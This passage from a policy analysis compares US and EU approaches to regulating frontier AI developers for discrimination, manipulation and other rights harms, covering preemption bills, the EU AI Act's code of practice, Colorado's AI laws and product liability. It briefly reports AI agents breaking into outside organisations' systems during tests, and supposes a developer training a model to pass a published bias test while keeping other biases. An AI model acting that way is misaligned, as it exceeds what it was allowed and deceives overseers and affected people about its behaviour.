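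The sponsors also defend preemption itself. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said the bill would provide uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Knapp answers that the leading states are converging on something like a national standard. The catastrophe laws support his claim so far, because their definitions are nearly identical and a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. The patchwork argument would be stronger if ten states each required a different bias test, but on the better reading, the FRONTIER Act would not prevent that.

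### Pressure on state laws without a statute

While Congress has debated, the administration has tried to restrain the states itself. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order asked officials to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (2026).

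An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits and the loss of grants can make states reluctant to enforce one. The Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado's AI law, and the state then replaced the law. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law. An implied conflict would be hard to show for the Illinois bias test, because a developer could run the test and still obey federal law.

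In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

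Neither federal draft has become law. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends will have to be reintroduced. In June, Jung (2026) concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need support from both parties. In a new summary published on November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one.

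A federal floor would ease the conflict over state catastrophe laws, but someone would have to decide which law protects people more. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report stolen model weights within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. A state might require a report within 24 hours, but only after an injury. The state deadline would be shorter, but the federal requirement would cover more thefts, so a court could not decide which was more protective without deciding whether speed or coverage mattered more. A floor for catastrophic risk also would not establish whether a bias test was "more protective", so Congress would still need to make clear that states could require one.

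## The European Union's wider statute

The EU covered both catastrophes and harms to rights in a single statute, the AI Act of 2024. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include risks to fundamental rights and to society. Europeans then had much the same argument as Americans, but about how to apply the Act. Most of that argument took place during the drafting of a code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply.

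### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and no minimum financial loss. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, divide its definition into three elements:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
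- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models.

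The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a procedure for applying the definition. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. It must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead. It also reports on this work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

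A developer that refuses to sign can comply with the Act in another way. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Only formal EU technical standards can create one, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners. From the first draft, they separated the risks that every developer had to assess from a list of additional risks. The third draft, of March 2025, renamed the additional risks "optional" and moved discrimination into that list, according to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). The optional list also included risks to privacy, freedom of expression and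 democratic processes. Four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The drafters made some risks optional because they thought these were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", an explanation quoted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the GDPR and two laws on large online platforms. The chapters on AI systems mainly bind the companies that build and use particular products, such as a hiring tool, so in effect the drafters were leaving bias to companies downstream of the developer. Their reasoning matches the third premise of the American narrow position, that existing law already covers the other harms.

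The final code, published in July 2025, dropped the word "optional" but kept the same four risks as the only ones every signatory must treat as systemic. It returned discrimination and the other rights risks to the general process developers use to look for further systemic risks.

### What a developer must do about discrimination

That process has three steps. The developer first lists the risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. The code gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" for this list, including non-discrimination, so a developer cannot ignore the subject. The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. An appendix lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can give rise to a systemic risk. Finally, the developer uses the three elements of the Act's definition to decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

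If the developer reasonably concludes that discrimination is not systemic, it has no further duty on the subject under this chapter, so it does not have to run the name-swapping test on résumés or publish any measure of bias. If it concludes that discrimination is systemic, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and set a criterion for acceptable risk. It may release the model only if the risk meets that criterion.

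The four named risks go straight to this second stage. For each, the developer must define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. When assessing discrimination, a developer can use another kind of criterion if capability levels are unsuitable. That flexibility is sensible because bias is a tendency, and even a model with limited abilities can rank women below equally qualified men.

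The developer's own decision therefore determines how much work it has to do. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses the term "risk hacking" for the danger that companies will choose measurements that put their products in a less regulated class. The paper is about AI systems rather than models, but the incentive is similar. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. There is no accepted scale for comparing the severity of, say, 1,000 lost job interviews and 1,000 exposed medical records, so a developer that wanted to call the risk minor would have plenty of room to do so.

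The AI Office receives the developer's report and can challenge that judgment. But the code doesn't require the developer to publish the full report, so a rejected applicant or a campaign group may have no way to check whether the developer considered bias at all. SB 53 covers fewer risks but requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

### Whether a systemic risk must come from advanced capabilities

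The drafters also had a textual reason for treating discrimination differently. In a statement published with the final code, the experts who chaired the work on the safety chapter say the definition centers on risks specific to capabilities at or beyond the current frontier. Older and weaker models also discriminate, so on the chairs' view a developer could argue that discrimination is not specific to the frontier.

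Critics answer that a risk can be systemic because so many people use the model. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, report that the Act's lead negotiators made this argument in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. CDT adds that the third draft created a second test. A model already had to be powerful enough for the Act's systemic-risk rules to apply, and the draft also required each risk to result from that power. CDT thinks the first test should be enough, since models that meet it are likely to become the foundation for many products.

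Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read "specific to". Suppose an older model and the newest model each lower a group's chance of getting an interview by two percentage points. If the newest model screens ten million applicants from that group, the group loses 200,000 interviews.

On the first reading, a risk meets the definition only if its whole category is new to the most advanced models. That excludes discrimination, but it also excludes cyberattacks, because older models can help with those too. This reading would exclude most of what the definition otherwise covers, which is a good reason to reject it.

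The second reading compares levels of risk, so a danger counts if the most advanced models make it significantly worse. Help with biological weapons can count because a stronger model gives an attacker more help. The 200,000 lost interviews do not count because the newest model is no more biased than the old one. If its gap were six points instead of two, they might.

On the third reading, the risk only has to come from capabilities that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if weaker models also have them. Discrimination could then count as such a risk in both cases.

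Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading best describes the current law. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to computing power and benchmark scores, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. The AI Office also assumes in its guidelines that only the most advanced models have these capabilities.

The critics' best textual evidence is Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it describes systemic risks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The Act's definition of systemic risk requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and it mentions reach only as a reason why a risk might have a significant impact on the market. The code likewise treats reach as something that can contribute to a systemic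 risk but cannot replace the required elements.

The two sides may be closer on discrimination than their readings suggest. CDT cites research finding that larger language models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even as they got better at understanding the dialect. If that pattern holds for current models, bias can increase with capability and so satisfy the second reading. But a developer would find the pattern only by testing for it, and the code requires thorough testing only after the developer has classed the risk as systemic.

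Hacker and colleagues see a further problem in the comparison with the most advanced models. When better models appear, an older one can fall outside the definition even though its faults have not changed and the same hospitals and employers still use it. They also object to the requirement of an impact on the EU market, which, read narrowly, could exclude an injury to dignity or democratic debate that costs nobody much money. They prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of the rules that constitute the market, but accept that the wording is not conclusive.

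### How well other EU laws cover the gap

The drafters also reasoned that other laws deal better with rights. CDT reviewed the laws they named and found that each only partly covers developers.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights and elections. This duty covers a developer that runs such a service, but not one that only sells access to its model. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the dominant technology companies, does not require them to assess risks to rights. The GDPR can bind a developer directly, but only in how it handles personal data.

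The AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems is the most relevant to bias. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers among the high-risk uses. If the vendor in the California example sold its résumé scorer in France, this chapter would require the vendor to manage risks to fundamental rights and examine its data for bias.

CDT objects that a vendor must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by supplying technical information. It argues that redesigning the tool is unlikely to affect bias that comes from the underlying model. This is slightly overstated, because a vendor can change its prompt, hide names or stop penalising career breaks, and such changes sometimes work. But the more dependable remedy in the 2025 hiring experiment required access to the model's internal calculations,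 which a vendor doesn't have if it can use the model only through the developer's servers.

The bigger problem is that the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2, 2028. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

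The delay was partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism to CDT's, that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. She also thinks the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU time.

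In July 2025 the final code left discrimination largely to the rules on AI systems, and less than a year later legislators postponed those rules by 16 months. European equality law still forbids employers to discriminate, even unintentionally, and a French applicant could sue the retailer just as a Californian could. Until December 2027, however, neither the developer's code nor the vendor's high-risk duties will ensure that anyone tests the tool for bias before the retailer uses it.

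### What developers and regulators have done

Companies' published policies are only weak evidence that the code influenced how they treat manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework two months after the final code appeared, but OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework the month after the third draft made assessing manipulation compulsory. A company that signs the code has to assess manipulation for the AI Office whatever its own policy covers. OpenAI's framework also leaves out discrimination, because it covers only catastrophic harm.

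On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff that July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

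The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. She did not mention discrimination or manipulation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under the Act, so the requests may cover more than she described.

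The first investigations concern a kind of danger that American catastrophe statutes also address. During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. The Commission is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

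An emergency dominated these four months of enforcement, so they cannot show how the AI Office will treat rights in a quieter year. They are consistent with the fourth premise of the narrow position, that the risks on a long list compete for scarce attention. But a regulator with a shorter list would probably have put the same incidents first, so the early record does not show that the wider definition distracted anyone.

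### Whether the wider definition protects more people

The five hypothetical cases that tested the American definitions give different results under the European code.

| Case | American catastrophe statutes | What the EU code requires of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring screen denies 80,000 people an interview | Outside the definition | Consider discrimination; test for it thoroughly only if the developer classes it as systemic |
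| A campaign uses a model to shift an election by 1.5 points | Outside the definition | Assess and limit the risk as harmful manipulation |
| The private conversations of 100 million users leak | Probably outside | Consider privacy; assess cyber offence, which would cover a break-in by the model |
| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides over two years | Outside, except on a strained reading | Consider the risk to public mental health |
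| AI agents defraud a million people of $1,200 each | Depends on whether the frauds are one incident | Probably assess the risk as harmful manipulation or loss of control |

The largest difference is in the election case. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This definition does not require deaths or property loss. A signatory must test for this capability before release and justify the level of risk it accepts, which no American catastrophe statute requires. The developer still chooses that level, and it may be unclear whether the code covers a developer that quietly gives its own assistant a political preference, since the definition uses the word "enabling". Even so, the code gives developers a duty where American law probably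 has none.

The rules protect much less against discrimination in the hiring case than against manipulation, even though the Act's definition mentions fundamental rights and not manipulation. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of manipulation, while discrimination has to pass a test that the developer applies to itself. An American legislature would therefore achieve little by adding "risks to civil rights" to the definition of catastrophe unless the statute also specified which tests a developer must run.

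The EU has also addressed one rights harm more directly. Hacker and colleagues describe how the model Grok produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. They add that less advanced image models can do the same, so a focus on frontier capabilities is a poor fit for this harm. The amending law that delayed the high-risk rules also bans AI systems that generate such images, including "nudification" apps, from December 2026. The ban applies regardless of how much computing power went into the model, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the risk is systemic.

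The Commission could do something similar for discrimination by adding it to the code's named risks. The chairs recommended reviewing the code about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027, a few months before the high-risk rules are due to apply. To add discrimination under the current guidelines, the reviewers would need evidence that advanced models make it significantly worse. Without that evidence, the Commission would have to read "specific to" more broadly or ask legislators to change the definition.

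## Ways to put rights duties on developers without widening the catastrophe statute

Legislators can place duties on developers without changing the definition of catastrophe. They could write a discrimination law that binds developers, make developers inform the companies that build on their models, or let injured people sue under product liability law. They could also have developers include test results on other harms in the reports that catastrophe statutes already require.

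### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado passed the broadest American law of the first kind in May 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers of these "high-risk" systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the Act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact.

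A court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had met the Act's more specific duties. It had to:

- give deployers documents on the system's training data, its limitations and how the developer had evaluated it for discrimination;
- publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination;
- warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of discovering that the system had probably caused discrimination, or of receiving a credible report that it had.

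In the California hiring example, the vendor of the résumé scorer would clearly have been a developer under this law. If the retailer had reported that the tool discriminated against women, the vendor would have had to warn its other customers, which California law does not require.

How the Act applied to frontier developers was less clear. The bill as introduced would have required developers of general-purpose models to explain the models' design, training data and limitations to companies that wanted to build on them, but legislators removed those duties before passing it. The final Act could still cover a general-purpose model if a customer used it to make important decisions, because a system's status depended on its use. It excluded chatbots whose usage policies banned discriminatory or harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in such a decision. However, the duty of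 care extended only to discrimination from "intended and contracted uses", so a developer whose terms prohibited use in hiring could have argued that it owed no care to applicants whom a customer ranked with its model anyway.

### The lawsuit over the Act

Colorado never enforced the Act. Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, xAI, the developer of the model Grok, sued Attorney General Philip Weiser to block the Act.

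xAI had to argue for a broad reading of the Act to show that it was affected. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) called Grok a high-risk system because customers used it for important decisions, and listed screening résumés and processing mortgage documents among Grok's possible uses. On that reading, the Act bound a frontier developer directly. No court has decided whether that reading is correct.

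xAI argued that the Act would violate its freedom of speech by forcing it to change Grok's answers. It also called the Act vague, objected that it regulated conduct outside Colorado, and accused the state of favouring some kinds of discrimination. For the last claim, xAI cited an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exemption was narrower than that description. It covered the use of AI solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes. An employer could have used a model to find more women to invite to apply, but the exemption did not mention preferring women when choosing among applicants.

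The speech claim is also easier to make about Grok's answers to political questions than about a score used to decide who gets an interview, and the Act mainly concerned outputs like the score.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. Three days later, at the parties' request, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the Act or any replacement passed in the same legislative session. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to make that request, and it had not done so by mid-November.

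### What replaced it

Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026. The legislature had passed it with one opposing vote in the Senate and six in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan committee whose recommendations the legislature adopted. The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the requirement for impact assessments.

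The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still requires developers to tell deployers about a decision tool's intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and important updates. But because the law covers only known limitations, a developer that has never tested for bias may have none to report.

The law also gives frontier developers a way to avoid these duties. A component supplier counts as a developer if it designs, markets or contracts for the component to be part of a covered decision tool, but not if someone else builds the component into such a tool without the supplier's actual knowledge. The law separately excludes chatbots that nobody markets or sets up for important decisions and whose usage policies forbid such use. A frontier developer that sold general access to its model and left hiring out of its marketing would probably have no duties to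 the résumé vendor. If it signed a contract to supply a model for scoring résumés, it would have to give the vendor documentation.

The new law is stronger on dividing liability. In a suit under Colorado's discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer by their share of responsibility. If it awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 40 per cent at fault, the vendor's share is $40,000, and a contract that made the retailer cover it would be void. However, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. The law also creates no new right to sue, so courts may still have to decide whether the older discrimination laws bind a particular developer.

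The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the court order will probably delay enforcement. Colorado scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). If the state adopted final rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17 to request an injunction, and the attorney general could not punish violations that occurred before the court ruled. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature provided $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

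### Informing the companies that build on a model

The EU has a duty similar to the one Colorado's legislators removed from their 2024 bill. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that want to build on those models. The information must help those companies understand the models' capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties under the Act. Article 53 applies to models well below the systemic-risk threshold, though it exempts many open-source ones.

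An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers must also record any methods they used to detect bias in that data, but in a separate file that the AI Office can request. A French vendor building a résumé scorer could therefore learn where the training text came from without learning whether the developer had tested the model on résumés.

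Article 53 places a light burden on developers because it mostly requires them to write down what they already know. But a developer that has not run the name-swapping test has no result to share, and fear of liability may discourage it from doing so. Any information it does share is most useful to a company with a legal duty to act on it, and the vendor's duties to manage bias do not begin until December 2027.

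The Commission could improve the system without a new statute, because Article 53 lets it amend the annex as technology develops. If it added the results of specified bias tests to the annex, developers would have to run those tests to complete the documents.

### Product liability

Product liability law lets people recover for injuries that defective products cause. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin (D-IL) and Josh Hawley (R-MO), would settle the question for AI systems. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue, generally within four years, even over harm that happened before the bill became law.

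PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill's main grounds for suing a developer, including defective design and inadequate warnings. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, makes a smaller change. It creates no new duty, but it prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

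Many courts treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury at an acceptable cost. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, and a $5 million change would prevent 40 injuries averaging $500,000 in losses. The change would prevent $20 million in losses, so a court would probably find the original design defective. If the developer knew about the weakness and did not tell users, it could separately be liable for failure to warn, because a warning might have led them to stop sooner or seek help.

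These rules suit the chatbot cases that prompted the bill. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors cite the deaths of several teenagers. The rules suit discrimination cases less well, partly because it is hard to trace the injury to the defect. If bias lowers a group's selection rate from 30 to 28 per cent, a model that screens 100,000 members of that group rejects 72,000, about 2,000 of them because of the bias. Each rejected applicant can therefore show only a one-in-36 chance that the bias caused the rejection, whereas a plaintiff normally has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. Disparate impact law makes it easier to establish discrimination because it compares selection rates for whole groups.

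Product liability also fits many rights harms poorly because it developed around physical injury and property damage, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses under it. An insult to someone's dignity, or the unfairness of being ranked by race, may cause neither kind of harm. Congress could define harm more broadly, which would help individuals who could prove distress or lost income. But it would do little about a chatbot that shifted an election, since no voter could show a personal loss from the result.

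Warnings are a weak remedy for bias as well. A developer could tell customers to test its model before using it for hiring, but that would cost the developer almost nothing and leave the bias in place. A vendor that substantially modified the model might also become liable under the bill, and the developer could then blame the vendor.

### One report with two levels of duty

Another option is to require developers to test for all serious harms and publish the results, but require them to reduce only the catastrophic risks. No American legislature has enacted such a law. SB 53 would be a natural starting point because it already requires a report with each new frontier model. The EU's code of practice is the closest existing system, but it lets developers decide whether discrimination deserves thorough testing.

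Under such a law, a developer might have to run the name-swapping test on 10,000 pairs of résumés, measure how much its model shifts users' political opinions, and check how often the model reveals personal data from its training. If the model gave expert help with a pathogen, the developer would have to reduce that risk before release. If the model produced a six-point gap in interview rates, the developer could release it but would have to publish the figure.

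The published figure could make other laws more effective. The vendor could choose a different model. A retailer that used the biased model anyway would find it harder to defend itself in a California court. A state attorney general could sue the developer for deception if it had advertised the model as unbiased.

The résumé test would cost $1,000 for 20,000 résumés, at five cents each. Persuasion tests cost much more because they need human participants. But a developer's largest cost might be the lawsuits that follow a bad result.

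This design has two main weaknesses. A developer could publish a terrible score every year and still obey the law, and buyers might have no better model to switch to. The developer could also train its model to ignore names in the published test while leaving other biases in place. To make this harder, regulators could change the tests regularly or keep some of the résumés secret until the developer ran them.

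### Comparing the designs

The designs address different gaps. There is a party gap when a law forbids a harm but does not bind the developer, and a remedy gap when victims cannot get redress.

| Design | Example and status | Gap it could close | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination law with duties for developers | Colorado's 2024 Act; replaced and never enforced | Party gap for discrimination | High: testing, documents, public statements and notices, with penalties of $20,000 per violation |
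| Information for deployers | Article 53 of the EU AI Act; in force | Part of the party gap, by helping deployers find and correct faults | Low: mostly documentation |
| Product liability | AI LEAD Act; in committee in June 2026 | Remedy gap for physical injury and similar harms | Low before an injury, but potentially very high damages afterwards |
| One report with two levels of duty | None enacted | Party gap for testing, and part of the remedy gap by supplying evidence | Moderate: tests, and lawsuits that use the results |

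None of these would close the rule gap for political persuasion, where American law probably does not forbid the conduct. Published tests would at least show whether a popular assistant favoured one party. An enforcement gap would also remain wherever a single office had to enforce the duty. Colorado, for example, has only a small budget for its new law.

Legislators could combine the designs, because Colorado's rule on dividing fault would work better if developers had to publish test results. A court could then assign most of the fault to a vendor that ignored a six-point gap the developer had disclosed, or assign more of it to the developer if the developer had skipped the test.
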